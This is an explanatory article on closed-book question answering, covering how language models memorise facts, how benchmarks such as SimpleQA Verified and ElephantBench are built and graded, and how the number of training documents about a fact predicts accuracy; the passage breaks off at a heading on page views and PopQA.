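# Closed-book question answering: testing what language models have memorised, and why obscure facts about people's lives are hard to recall

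## What it means to answer without a text

Closed-book question answering tests what a language model has memorised. A tester asks the model a factual question, such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", without giving it an encyclopedia article, web search or any other source. If the model replies "Florence", the answer came from the model itself. Researchers use these tests to measure how much models have memorised and which kinds of fact they tend to lose.

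### The model and its training

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. After "Dante was born in", a good model gives "Florence" a high probability and "Tuesday" a very low one. To write an answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it: p(w₁, …, w_N) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_N | w₁, …, w_{N−1}).

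Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers inside it (billions of them, in current models) that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts what comes next in an enormous collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. Nobody enters facts into the parameters by hand, and the model memorises them as a by-product of learning to predict the text. If many pages mention that Dante came from Florence, for example, the model learns to predict that.

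A pretrained model continues documents. Post-training, which uses far less computation than pretraining, turns it into a model that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Developers train it further on examples of good responses and reward it for outputs that people prefer or that a program can check. The model learns most of its facts in pretraining, but its habit of answering, or of replying "I don't know", comes mostly from post-training.

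Testing a model is also different from testing a product. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system built around several models and other parts, including web access, so typing the Dante question into ChatGPT is not necessarily a closed-book test.

### One question in three settings

A fact is usually written as a subject, a relation and an answer. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, give the example (Dante, born-in, Florence). A question states the subject and the relation and leaves out the answer. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, give the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" and list "Florence", "City of Florence" and even "Italy" as valid answers.

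In the closed-book setting, the model receives only the question. A correct answer shows that the model's parameters were enough to produce it, but not necessarily that they hold the fact. Petroni and colleagues report the top five birthplaces that BERT-large, an early model, predicted for the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti: Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna, with Rome and Florence tied for first. The right answer is Florence, but one would also expect a list of large Italian cities from a model that had learned only that Conti's name is Italian.

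In the easiest form of open-book question answering, a paragraph containing the answer appears above the question. Kandpal and colleagues reproduce one that opens "Dante was born in Florence in what is now Italy". The model only has to find the city and copy it. A correct answer about Dante does not show that the model read the paragraph, because a model that ignored it would probably still get the question right.

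We can tell whether a model answered from memory or from the supplied text only when the two disagree. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. On average, the models still gave the true capital about 30% of the time. Rewording the question could change that share by tens of percentage points for a single model, so it is hard to say how much a model generally relies on the text over its memory.

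With search allowed, the model has to work out what to look for, send a query and pick the answer out of the results. Success shows that these steps work together, but it is the weakest evidence of what the model has memorised. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) point out in *The FACTS Leaderboard* that a question is certain to need search only if its answer is missing from the training data, which nobody can guarantee for models trained on different data. They settled for obscure subjects and questions with several steps, and removed any question that one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could answer without search.

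Cheng and colleagues scored fifteen models in each setting, and the results show how separate these abilities are. OpenAI's o3 got 57.1% on the closed-book questions against 16.0% for GPT-5 mini. When the task was to write a response that stuck to a supplied document, the order reversed: 36.2% for o3, 58.3% for GPT-5 mini. (The tests use different questions, so it makes sense to compare two models on one test but not one model's scores across tests.)

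### How the test began

Petroni and colleagues used sentences with a gap instead of questions, because BERT, the best model they tried, had learned in pretraining to fill in hidden words. They turned facts into sentences such as "Dante was born in ___" and, without training the models further, checked whether they ranked the right word first out of about 21,000. BERT-large was right 74.5% of the time for one-to-one relations, such as capitals and countries, but 16.1% for people's birthplaces and 1.4% for birth dates. Always giving the most common answer for birth dates would have scored 1.9%. They took scores like these as a lower bound on what the models had memorised, since rewording a sentence sometimes worked better.

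A year later, *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) tested the same kind of memory on real questions and introduced the name "closed-book question answering". The paper compared a system that can look things up to a student in an open-book exam, and named its own version after the exam for which students have to memorise everything beforehand.

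Their model was Google's T5, which had also learned by restoring missing stretches of web text, but which could write out an answer of any length. They fine-tuned it (trained it briefly on a narrower task) on pairs of questions and answers, leaving out the documents that came with each question. Then they tested it on new questions from three collections: Natural Questions and WebQuestions, both drawn from what people type into search engines, and TriviaQA, from quiz leagues. An answer counted only if it matched a listed one, give or take capitals, articles and punctuation. These are the percentages correct:

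| Model | Parameters | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 220 million | 25.9 | 27.9 | 29.1 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 35.9 |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 43.4 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 50.1 |
| T5-11B, extra training on names and dates | 11 billion | 34.8 | 40.8 | 60.5 |

Bigger models did better on every dataset, but the gain from fifty times the parameters ranged from fewer than 7 points on Natural Questions to 21 on TriviaQA. The model in the last row had a further round of pretraining, in which the hidden words were always a name or a date in a Wikipedia sentence. Hiding random words in the same sentences brought no significant gain, so the choice of what to hide mattered. Surprisingly for a model with no text to consult, the best T5 variant narrowly beat the strongest open-book system in the comparison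 on WebQuestions, 42.8 to 42.4, though it lost on Natural Questions, 35.2 to 41.5.

Much of what the 2020 scores measured was memory of the practice questions. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, found that about 30% of the test questions in these collections had a near-duplicate among the practice questions. On Natural Questions, the 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 77.2% on repeated questions and 9.4% on questions whose answers had never come up in practice. This gap somewhat overstates the effect of repetition, because answers that never come up in practice are also likely to be rarer. Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, tested BART, a similar but smaller model, on a collection with only about 1% repeats, and it got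 1.5% right.

Later testers mostly skip the practice stage. Kandpal and colleagues show the model four sample questions with their answers and then ask the real one, which gives the model much less chance to learn facts just before the test.

### Knowing a fact and reciting a sentence

"Memorised" can refer to a fact or to the exact wording of a text. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) distinguishes knowing that Paris is the capital of France from remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France". To test word-for-word memory, a researcher gives the model the start of a training document and checks whether it reproduces the rest exactly. To test whether the model knows a fact, the researcher asks a question in words that the document never used.

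Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, ran both checks on documents about invented events, which no model could have seen before. Models often learned the facts without being able to reproduce the documents. Of the training materials they tried, bare lists of the facts worked worst, and varied documents such as news stories and blog posts worked better.

A model can also memorise a passage and still fail to answer questions about it. Wang and colleagues trained BART on small sets of Wikipedia passages until it could restore most of the blanked-out answers. When they then asked it questions about the same passages, it got most of them wrong.

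Reciting a memorised passage can still help a model answer a question. *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a student asked for the tenth decimal of π. No textbook prints the sentence "the tenth decimal of π is 5", but many print 3.1415926535, and a student who can recite that can count to the tenth decimal. Models scored higher on several question sets when prompted to write out a relevant passage before answering. The test remains closed-book because the passage also comes from the model's parameters.

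### Popularity and the long tail

Dante is an easy case because so many people have written about him, but most subjects have been written about far less. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes web text as following a steep power law, meaning roughly that mentions fall off in proportion to some power of a subject's rank. In the simplest such law, the thousandth most-mentioned person gets a thousandth of the mentions of the first. A few subjects take up much of the text, followed by a long tail of subjects and facts that each come up rarely, perhaps once. Models answer questions about this long tail much less reliably.

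Researchers often place a subject on this curve by its popularity, meaning how much public attention it gets. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) measures popularity by Wikipedia page views. Page views are a proxy for a more relevant measure, the number of training documents that contain the fact. Kandpal and colleagues could estimate that number directly only for models with public training data. Recent tests deliberately focus on obscure facts, because the strongest models now tend to agree on common questions. For example, the 1,094 questions in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) come from web pages chosen for their low exposure.

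### Five links in a chain

For a model to be marked correct when answering from memory, five steps must succeed in sequence. Even if each step succeeded 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones had, the model would score only about 59% (0.9⁵). A wrong answer alone is not enough to identify which step failed.

1. The fact was in the training text. Fouilhé and colleagues mention that Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 World Cup final, which no model trained before the match can have stored. Cheng and colleagues try to secure this link by using only facts found in Wikipedia, on the common assumption that every developer trains on it.

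2. Training stored the fact. Roberts and colleagues warn that nothing in the training procedure guarantees this for any particular fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, test for it by giving a model the passage in which the fact appeared, cut off just before the answer. By this measure GPT-5 and Gemini 3 held 95 to 98% of some 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

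3. The question brings it out. When Calderon and colleagues asked about the same facts in plain questions, varying the wording and the direction, those models failed on 25 to 33% of them unless they could first generate some text to work through the problem.

4. The model chooses to answer. In the closed-book test run by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-5 mini declined about two thirds of the questions and so scored 16.0%, roughly half the 30.6% of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which almost always answered. On the questions each one attempted, GPT-5 mini was right 49.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 32.3%.

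5. The grader accepts the answer. Asked who plays Red in *Orange Is the New Black*, T5 gave the actress's full name, Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew. The answer key said Kate Mulgrew, and the automatic check marked it wrong. Roberts and colleagues went through 150 such "wrong" answers by hand and found that only 62% of them really were.

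## How a closed-book test is built and scored

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample question from the test of the same name: "On what day, month, and year was Algerian artist Mohammed Racim born?" The expected answer is June 24, 1896. To get from facts like this to a score, testers word the questions, put them to a model, grade the replies and combine the grades. Their choices can change the score by several points, and sometimes change which model ranks first.

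### Writing the question

SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned-up subset of SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions from OpenAI. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues built SimpleQA because the older collections, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, had become so easy that they no longer distinguished strong models from one another (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024).

Human annotators wrote the questions, and each question needed a single, indisputable answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" would fail because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both correct, so the annotator had to ask "which city" or "which company". For the same reason, annotators had to write "what year" or "what date" instead of "when", which is why the Racim question asks for the "day, month, and year". The answer also had to stay the same over time. A birth date doesn't change, but a question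 about a television character's partner had to name the season. The answer had to be available by the end of 2023 so that the test would be fair to any model whose training data ran at least that far.

The questions also had to be hard. While writing each one, the annotator saw four answers from OpenAI models, which for most of the project were all versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. Because of this filter, called adversarial collection, a model that scores 40% on SimpleQA has not necessarily memorised 40% of facts in general. The filter could also have made the test hard only for OpenAI's models, so Wei and colleagues tested models from Anthropic too. The best of these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 28.9% right, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o.

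A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first one's answer. Questions were kept only if the two answers agreed and their sources came from at least two different websites. Finally, a third annotator answered 1,000 of the finished questions and matched the key on 94.4%. Of the 56 misses, 15 were grading mistakes and 13 were the annotator's mistakes. The other 28 came from faults in the test itself, so Wei and colleagues estimate its error rate at about 3%. For example, reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve, and John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

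A language model can do much of the work of writing and checking questions. For *Chinese SimpleQA*, He, Li and colleagues (2024) had one write 10,000 questions and answers from encyclopedia articles and similar texts. They dropped the roughly 37% that four strong models all answered correctly, then used a model with web search to remove questions that broke their rules or had wrong answers. Two people checked each remaining question, which left about 3,000. The rules were close to OpenAI's. One example they give of an unacceptable question asks in which year the emperor Zhu Qizhen took the throne, since he did so in both 1435 and 1457.

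### Putting the question to a model

The tester then sends the question to the model with search and other tools switched off. Any accompanying instructions can matter as much as the question. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page reports that the research group, which runs the test itself, used to send only the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. In August 2026 Epoch began adding a note that describes the exercise as a guessing game with no penalty for errors and asks for a single best guess. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%, and Epoch retired the old scores.

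Other testers instead tell the model to admit ignorance rather than guess, as in the prompt for *ElephantBench*, the test introduced in *Blind Men and the Elephant*. Both choices are acceptable, but scores collected under the two instructions are not comparable.

The model then generates its reply token by token, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects each pick. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and higher values make it pick less probable ones more often. Under its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the testing company Artificial Analysis uses 0 for models that answer directly and 0.6 for models that generate thinking (text for themselves) before the final answer, unless the developer recommends something else. For short factual questions, temperature seems to make little difference. ElephantBench tested four models at temperatures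 0 and 1, and the share of fully correct answers changed by less than half a percentage point. The number of tries matters more. Accepting any correct answer out of several raises the score, so most leaderboards count one answer per question.

### Grading the reply

The simplest grader is an exact string match, the kind of automatic check that rejected Kate Mulgrew's full name. It is cheap and perfectly consistent, but it cannot recognise the same date in another format either. The usual replacement is a second language model, which receives the question, the expected answer and the reply, and chooses a grade. Wei and colleagues use three grades:

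- *correct*, if the reply contains the whole expected answer and nothing that contradicts it;
- *incorrect*, if anything in the reply contradicts the expected answer, even with a hedge;
- *not attempted*, if the reply leaves out some or all of the expected answer but does not contradict it.

Here is how the two methods would treat some possible replies to the Racim question:

| Reply | Exact string match | Three-grade definitions |
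|---|---|---|
| June 24, 1896 | right | correct |
| 24 June 1896 | wrong | correct |
| He was born on June 24, 1896. | wrong | correct |
| June 25, 1896 | wrong | incorrect |
| 1896 | wrong | not attempted |
| I don't know. | wrong | not attempted |

A looser string match, which looks for the expected answer anywhere in the reply, would accept the full sentence but still reject "24 June 1896". It would also wrongly accept "It was certainly not June 24, 1896". If the list of accepted answers to the question about Dante's city of birth included "Italy", a model could be marked correct without naming a city.

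The reply "1896" is true but leaves out the day and month, so by the definitions it counts as not attempted. In practice, though, the grader marked some of the third annotator's answers incorrect for similar omissions, such as giving only a year when the question asked for a month and year. In the examples in the grader's instructions, the grade for an incomplete answer also depends on how the model presents it. When the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, "Malia" alone is incorrect, but naming Malia and admitting uncertainty about the other child counts as not attempted.

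Numerical answers need a separate grading rule. The original instructions required a figure to be right to the last significant digit of the expected answer. If the expected answer was 120k, then 115k and 124k passed and 113k failed. But when it was an exact count, such as 8,282 United Nations volunteers, the grader failed a reply of 8,333. Haas and colleagues instead added an acceptable range to each numerical answer, which for the volunteers was 8,199 to 8,365. They allowed about 1% either way for mid-sized numbers and about 5% for very large ones, and required an exact match for small counts.

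To find the grader's other weak spots, they had it grade each reply ten times at a high temperature, then read the replies whose grades varied most. One problem was extra detail around a correct answer, so they revised the instructions to have the grader ignore such detail unless it contradicts the expected answer. Another was replies that list several possible answers. The original rules counted these as incorrect, but the revised rules count them as "not attempted" unless the model eventually settles on one.

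Model graders are usually accurate. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with two of the grades. On ElephantBench, each question has at least two expected answers, and the grader counts how many of them a reply covers. Its grades matched those of human annotators 90 to 93% of the time, and both sets of grades ranked four models in the same order.

### Three scores from the same grades

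Let c be the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones and n the number of questions not attempted. Then:

- accuracy = c / (c + i + n)
- accuracy among attempted questions = c / (c + i)
- F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

F is the harmonic mean of the other two, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. The reciprocals are (c + i + n)/c and (c + i)/c, and their average is (2c + 2i + n)/(2c), so F is 2c/(2c + 2i + n). A harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller of its two numbers, so a model cannot get a high F by answering a few easy questions and declining the rest.

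Suppose that two models take a test of 1,000 questions:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Accuracy | Accuracy among attempted | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 500 | 400 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Model B | 450 | 100 | 450 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.58 |

F is 1,000/1,900 (about 0.53) for model A and 900/1,550 (about 0.58) for model B. A has the higher accuracy but the lower F, because its 50 extra correct answers came with 300 extra wrong ones. Both rankings are valid, since someone who can check every answer might prefer A, while someone who has to rely on the answers would be better off with B.

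The same reversal happens with real models. In Haas and colleagues' results, OpenAI's o4-mini got 23.0% of the questions right and GPT-5 mini only 17.3%, but GPT-5 mini had the higher F, 24.6 to 23.4. GPT-5 mini attempted 40% of the questions, while o4-mini attempted nearly all of them.

Accuracy also understates how much a cautious model has memorised. If a new instruction made A and B guess at every question they had declined, and each got a fifth of those guesses right, A would rise to 520 correct answers and B to 540, so B would have the higher accuracy as well. When a model attempts every question, n is zero and all three scores are equal. Models attempt nearly every question in Epoch's runs since August 2026, for which Epoch reports plain accuracy.

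### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

Haas and colleagues cut SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000, and tracked the F of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as they went:

| Step | Questions left | F of Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA as published | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-identical questions | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 | 55.0 |
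| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Correct or remove answers on which sources conflict | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Give numerical answers an acceptable range | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Keep the hardest 1,000 | 1,000 | 55.6 |

SimpleQA had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, 2.7% of the test, so a model that had memorised one good list of these dates could have gained almost three points. Haas and colleagues suspect that the annotators' incentives caused this repetition. Dates were also overrepresented, making up about a third of the answers, compared with 22% in the new version.

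Repairing the answer key changed this model's score more than removing duplicates did. Its F rose by 4.4 points once Haas and colleagues had dealt with conflicting sources and allowed for approximate numbers, so some of its apparent memory failures were due to faults in the answer key.

The last step reversed most of that gain. To leave room for improvement, Haas and colleagues dropped questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all answered correctly. When choosing among similar questions in the earlier steps, they had also favoured ones that all three got wrong. On average, models scored about the same on the new test as on the old one, but GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 did significantly worse, by 3.5 to 4.4 points of F. GPT-4o was one of the three models used to filter the questions, and the two Claude models are successors of another, so at least part of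 their drop probably comes from how the questions were selected.

### Current scores, and scores with search

Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of SimpleQA Verified correctly, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of an accuracy a is √(a(1 − a)/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points when a is near one half, so the 17.6-point gain is too large to be sampling noise. Haas and colleagues had earlier measured 55.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the 0.8-point difference between the two runs is well within the noise.

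The most current closed-book results for the newest models are on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page. This test has 3,000 questions from business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities, and each model answers them once, without tools. As of December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy when it made this version, so most models score lower on it than on the previous one.

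The main figure on the page is a net score instead of F. It runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer cancels a right one, and declining to answer doesn't change the score. Claude Fable 5.2 also has the highest net score, at 67. Subtracting that from the 79% it answered correctly suggests that it got about 12% of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered about 9%. Its F would then be about 83%.

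Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did *not* get right, rather than among all questions. For Claude Fable 5.2, this works out to a little over half (12 out of 21). Gemini 4 Carbon has one of the lowest rates, at 4%, so when it didn't give the right answer, it almost always declined or gave a partial answer. The top-ranked model can also depend on the measure. When the first version of the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Grok 4 first on accuracy and Claude 4.1 Opus first on the net score.

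None of these accuracies is in the high nineties. Scores that high on SimpleQA and similar tests usually come from runs with search, and Haas and colleagues found that models with tools got nearly everything right on SimpleQA Verified. Search helps this much because annotators had to link each answer to a web page that supports it, and Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 original questions. A model with search only has to find such a page and copy the answer. If it finds the page the annotator used, it may also reproduce the key's mistakes. A model working from memory can't copy those mistakes, so even one that had memorised every fact would probably score only about 97% on the original SimpleQA, of which 3% is faulty.

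Search also hides differences in what models have memorised. He et al. found that GPT-4o led Qwen2.5-3B, which has only 3 billion parameters, by 42.4 F-score points on Chinese SimpleQA. The lead shrank to 9.3 points when both models received search results.

### What else can move a score

For a closed-book test, the training text should contain the fact but not the test question. Lewis and colleagues showed that repeats between practice and test questions inflated T5's early scores. Even without a practice stage, a published test and its answers can leak into the web text that developers use for pretraining, and a model may then memorise the answers. Epoch suspects this happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct on SimpleQA Verified.

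One defence against leaks is to keep most of the questions private. Artificial Analysis compared the net scores of 86 models on its public and private questions and found a correlation of 0.991, with the public scores lower by 0.2 points on average. If leaks had helped many models, the public scores should have been higher than the private ones. But the average doesn't rule out that leaks helped a particular model.

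Some answers are easy to guess from the wording of the question. SimpleQA Verified includes the question of which famous drummer opened a fish taco restaurant in Norco, California, in 2004. The answer is Travis Barker, but a model that had memorised nothing about the restaurant could still guess from among the famous drummers from southern California. Haas and colleagues labelled 3.7% of the questions, including this one, as needing reasoning. They labelled 7.3% as needing several steps, such as one about the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry, which a model can work out from two birth dates. Racim's birthday is a much purer test of memory, because a model that knew only the year would have about one chance in 365 of guessing the day.

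Ambiguous names cause a different problem. One SimpleQA question has to give a nationality, profession and year of birth to identify the Colombian footballer Juan Guzmán. Still, one model replied that it could find no such player and suggested the name might be slightly different. The original grader could not settle whether this counted as an attempt to answer. Describing a subject instead of naming it seems to make little difference on average. The ElephantBench team wrote questions of both kinds. One names Mother Teresa, for example, and its counterpart describes her as the Albanian-born nun who founded the Missionaries of Charity. Across eight leading models, the share of fully correct answers differed by only 0.65 percentage points between the two kinds.

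The mix of languages and topics can also change the ranking. On Chinese SimpleQA overall, OpenAI's o1-preview beat Doubao-pro-32k, from the Chinese company ByteDance, with an F of 67.9 against 65.3. On the questions about Chinese culture, Doubao led by 61.8 to 45.7. An overall score therefore depends partly on which facts the testers chose.

The hardest case for an answer key is a fact with more than one documented account. SimpleQA's annotators tried to avoid such facts, but ElephantBench consists entirely of them. Its makers started from web pages that a standard quality filter rejects. A language model compared related pages and picked out 4,127 contradictions, and another model turned them into 8,254 candidate questions. A model with web search then looked for independent support for each answer, and people reviewed the results. The remaining 1,094 questions come from only about 400 separate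 contradictions, so the test is less varied than its size suggests.

A model gets full marks only if it gives every documented answer and no wrong one. The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, did this on 52.4% of the questions. On another 45.3% it gave one documented answer but left out another, and it failed outright on only 2.4%. So even without search, a model can score in the high nineties if any documented answer counts as correct. This also suggests that many of the facts, such as Mother Teresa's birth date, are less obscure than the pages they came from.

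Her case also shows why an incomplete answer can be as good as a complete one. Some websites give her birth date as August 26, 1910, and others as August 27. According to the fuller replies, she was born on the 26th and baptised on the 27th, which she regarded as her true birthday. Of the 32 models, 18 gave both dates, 13 gave only one, and the remaining model failed. A model that replies "August 26" has arguably answered correctly, and it would get full marks under SimpleQA's rules if the answer key listed that date. ElephantBench counts it as partial recall because models are prompted to give every reported value they can remember. Its scores are therefore a better measure of how much of the disagreement between sources a model has memorised than of how often the model is right.

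When sources disagree, models are more likely to recall both accounts if more pages support the less common one. Most developers do not disclose their training data, so the ElephantBench team counted supporting pages in a public collection of web text. They then compared questions on which the more common account had equal support. When the less common account had one standard deviation more pages, on a logarithmic scale, the share of models that gave both answers was about 15 percentage points higher.

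## How often a fact is written about, and how well models answer

As with disputed facts, models answer best about undisputed facts that come up often in their training text. Researchers have found this repeatedly since 2022, but they have measured frequency in different ways, and some measures predict accuracy much better than others.

### Attention, mentions and relevant documents

Take Dante's city of birth again. Researchers use three numbers to estimate how much training text there is about such a fact:

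- public attention to the subject, such as the monthly views of Dante's Wikipedia article;
- the number of training documents that mention Dante;
- the relevant document count, which is the number of training documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

The number of documents that state that Dante was born in Florence would be a better measure than any of these three. But a person or a model has to read the documents to count them, so most studies use a substitute.

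Page views are the easiest measure to get, because anyone can look them up. Testers have also counted links to a subject's Wikipedia article, votes for a film on the website IMDb, and statements about a subject in Wikidata, a free database of facts connected to Wikipedia. All of these are only proxies for how much text about the subject a model learned from. Page views also change over time. An actor who wins an award this year gains page views at once, but a model trained last year has learned from no more text about the actor than before.

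Counting mentions or relevant documents requires the training text itself or a similar public collection. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) counted how often the title of each of 6,048 academic papers appears together with the first author's name in two public collections of more than a trillion tokens each. For the question of who wrote a paper, this is close to a count of relevant documents. The count rose on average with the number of citations, so citations, a measure of attention, were a fair guide here to how often the title and name appear together in the text.

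A subject's popularity is a worse guide to whether models know a fact about it when people mention the subject often but the fact rarely. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives the example of a town's founding date. The town comes up in text about weather, sport and transport, but the date typically appears only in the history section of the town's Wikipedia article. The opposite is true of academic journals. A journal's Wikipedia article may attract few readers, but everyone who cites a paper from the journal names it, usually with a year.

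Relevant document counts can include pages that don't state the fact in question. For a question about where Dante was born, a page about his exile from Florence counts as relevant because it mentions both Dante and Florence, even if it doesn't give his place of birth.

### Counting the relevant documents

Kandpal and colleagues used three steps to count relevant documents in five collections of text, including those used to train two families of public models.

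1. They ran an entity linker over the text. This is a program that finds names and matches each one to an entry in a database, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person. For every entry, they stored a list of the documents in which it appears. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.
2. They ran the same program on the questions and answers from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Among the accepted answers, they chose the entry that came up most. If the question contained several names, they chose the one that appears most often in the same documents as the answer.
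3. They counted the documents that contain both. If the linker found no name in a question or answer, or if the count was zero, they dropped the question, because a zero was probably the linker's mistake.

To check the counts, they picked 300 questions from TriviaQA and read one supposedly relevant document for each. Only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% contained some relevant information, which gives the method a precision of about 60%. The partly relevant documents may still be useful. For example, one question asks which New York building designed by William Van Alen was the tallest brick building in the world in 1930. A page that credits him with the Chrysler Building but doesn't mention the record counts as only partly relevant, yet a model could learn the answer from it. The remaining 40% are noise, which probably makes the link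 between document counts and accuracy look weaker than it is.

Accuracy was still strongly linked to the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, a public model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the TriviaQA questions with around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000. That is roughly 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase. At this rate, the same gain takes 90 more documents for a fact that has 10, but 9,000 more for a fact that has 1,000. Accuracy also rose with model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters. The other model family, GPT-Neo, showed the same trends, and so did both families on Natural Questions.

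Would it have been enough to count mentions of the subject? At first sight, yes. Accuracy also rose with the number of documents that mention the subject alone, or the answer alone. But when Kandpal and colleagues looked only at questions whose subject and answer appear together in fewer than five documents, neither of the simpler counts correlated with accuracy any more. Their explanation is that well-known subjects appear alongside almost everything more often, including the answers to questions about them. The subject count predicts accuracy because it predicts the relevant document count, and once that is close to zero, further mentions of the subject don't help. If a million pages mention a footballer and three of them name his first school, the model's chance of naming the school depends on the three. (Accuracy was low for these questions to begin with, which leaves less for any count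 to predict.)

The counts also rank questions similarly whichever collection of text is used. Across the five collections, the rank correlations between the counts for TriviaQA questions were between 0.87 and 0.97. Researchers can therefore use a public collection as a stand-in for a secret one. But a fact that is rare in one collection is usually rare in the others, so gathering a different set of web pages probably won't help developers much in covering rare facts.

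*NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) comes closer to the ideal fourth number. It uses nanochat, a family of small models pretrained entirely on one public collection of 97 million documents. For each question, a search engine fetched up to 100 candidate documents, a program kept those that contained the answer, and a language model checked whether the surrounding passage answered the question. The last step removes documents that mention the answer without answering the question. For example, South Carolina was the answer to a question about which team won a women's basketball championship, and the program had kept a page about another team's loss to South Carolina. In Natural Questions, 73.9% of the questions had a document containing the answer, but only 66.2% had one that passed the final check.

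The models were more than twice as accurate on questions with over 50 confirmed documents as on questions with one to five. When the search had found no confirmed document, one of the larger models got only 0.8% of the Natural Questions right. So a small model almost never answers ordinary questions like these correctly unless it has seen the answer.

The smallest nanochat model, with 561 million parameters, showed no effect of frequency. Gu and colleagues suggest it is too small to memorise facts. But the model also got fewer than 3% of the Natural Questions right when given a passage containing the answer, so it may just be very bad at answering questions.

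### Deleting the documents

Kandpal and colleagues tested in two ways whether models do worse on rare facts simply because the questions are harder, rather than because fewer documents mention the facts. First, they looked at human accuracy on Natural Questions. The annotators, who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, were *most* accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. These questions tend to be simple, and the Wikipedia pages that answer them are usually short. The questions are therefore not especially hard to understand, although this result doesn't show whether people could have answered them from memory.

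The second test was an experiment in which the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a public text collection. They sorted the TriviaQA questions into groups by how many relevant documents each had (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), picked 100 questions from each group and deleted every document relevant to them, about 30% of C4. They then trained a second model from scratch on what was left and compared the two models on the chosen questions.

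The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but the two did about equally badly on questions that had few. The documents therefore seem to cause the correct answers, at least for common facts. The experiment shows little about rare facts, because the first model answered hardly any of those questions correctly.

One flaw is that the second model also had 30% less training and was slightly worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues dealt with this by comparing the models only on questions whose documents they had deleted, but a generally weaker model would answer fewer of those questions correctly anyway. It would have been better to compare the drop on these questions with the drop on questions about equally common facts whose documents they had kept. Still, a slight general weakness is unlikely to explain a large drop.

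### Page views and PopQA

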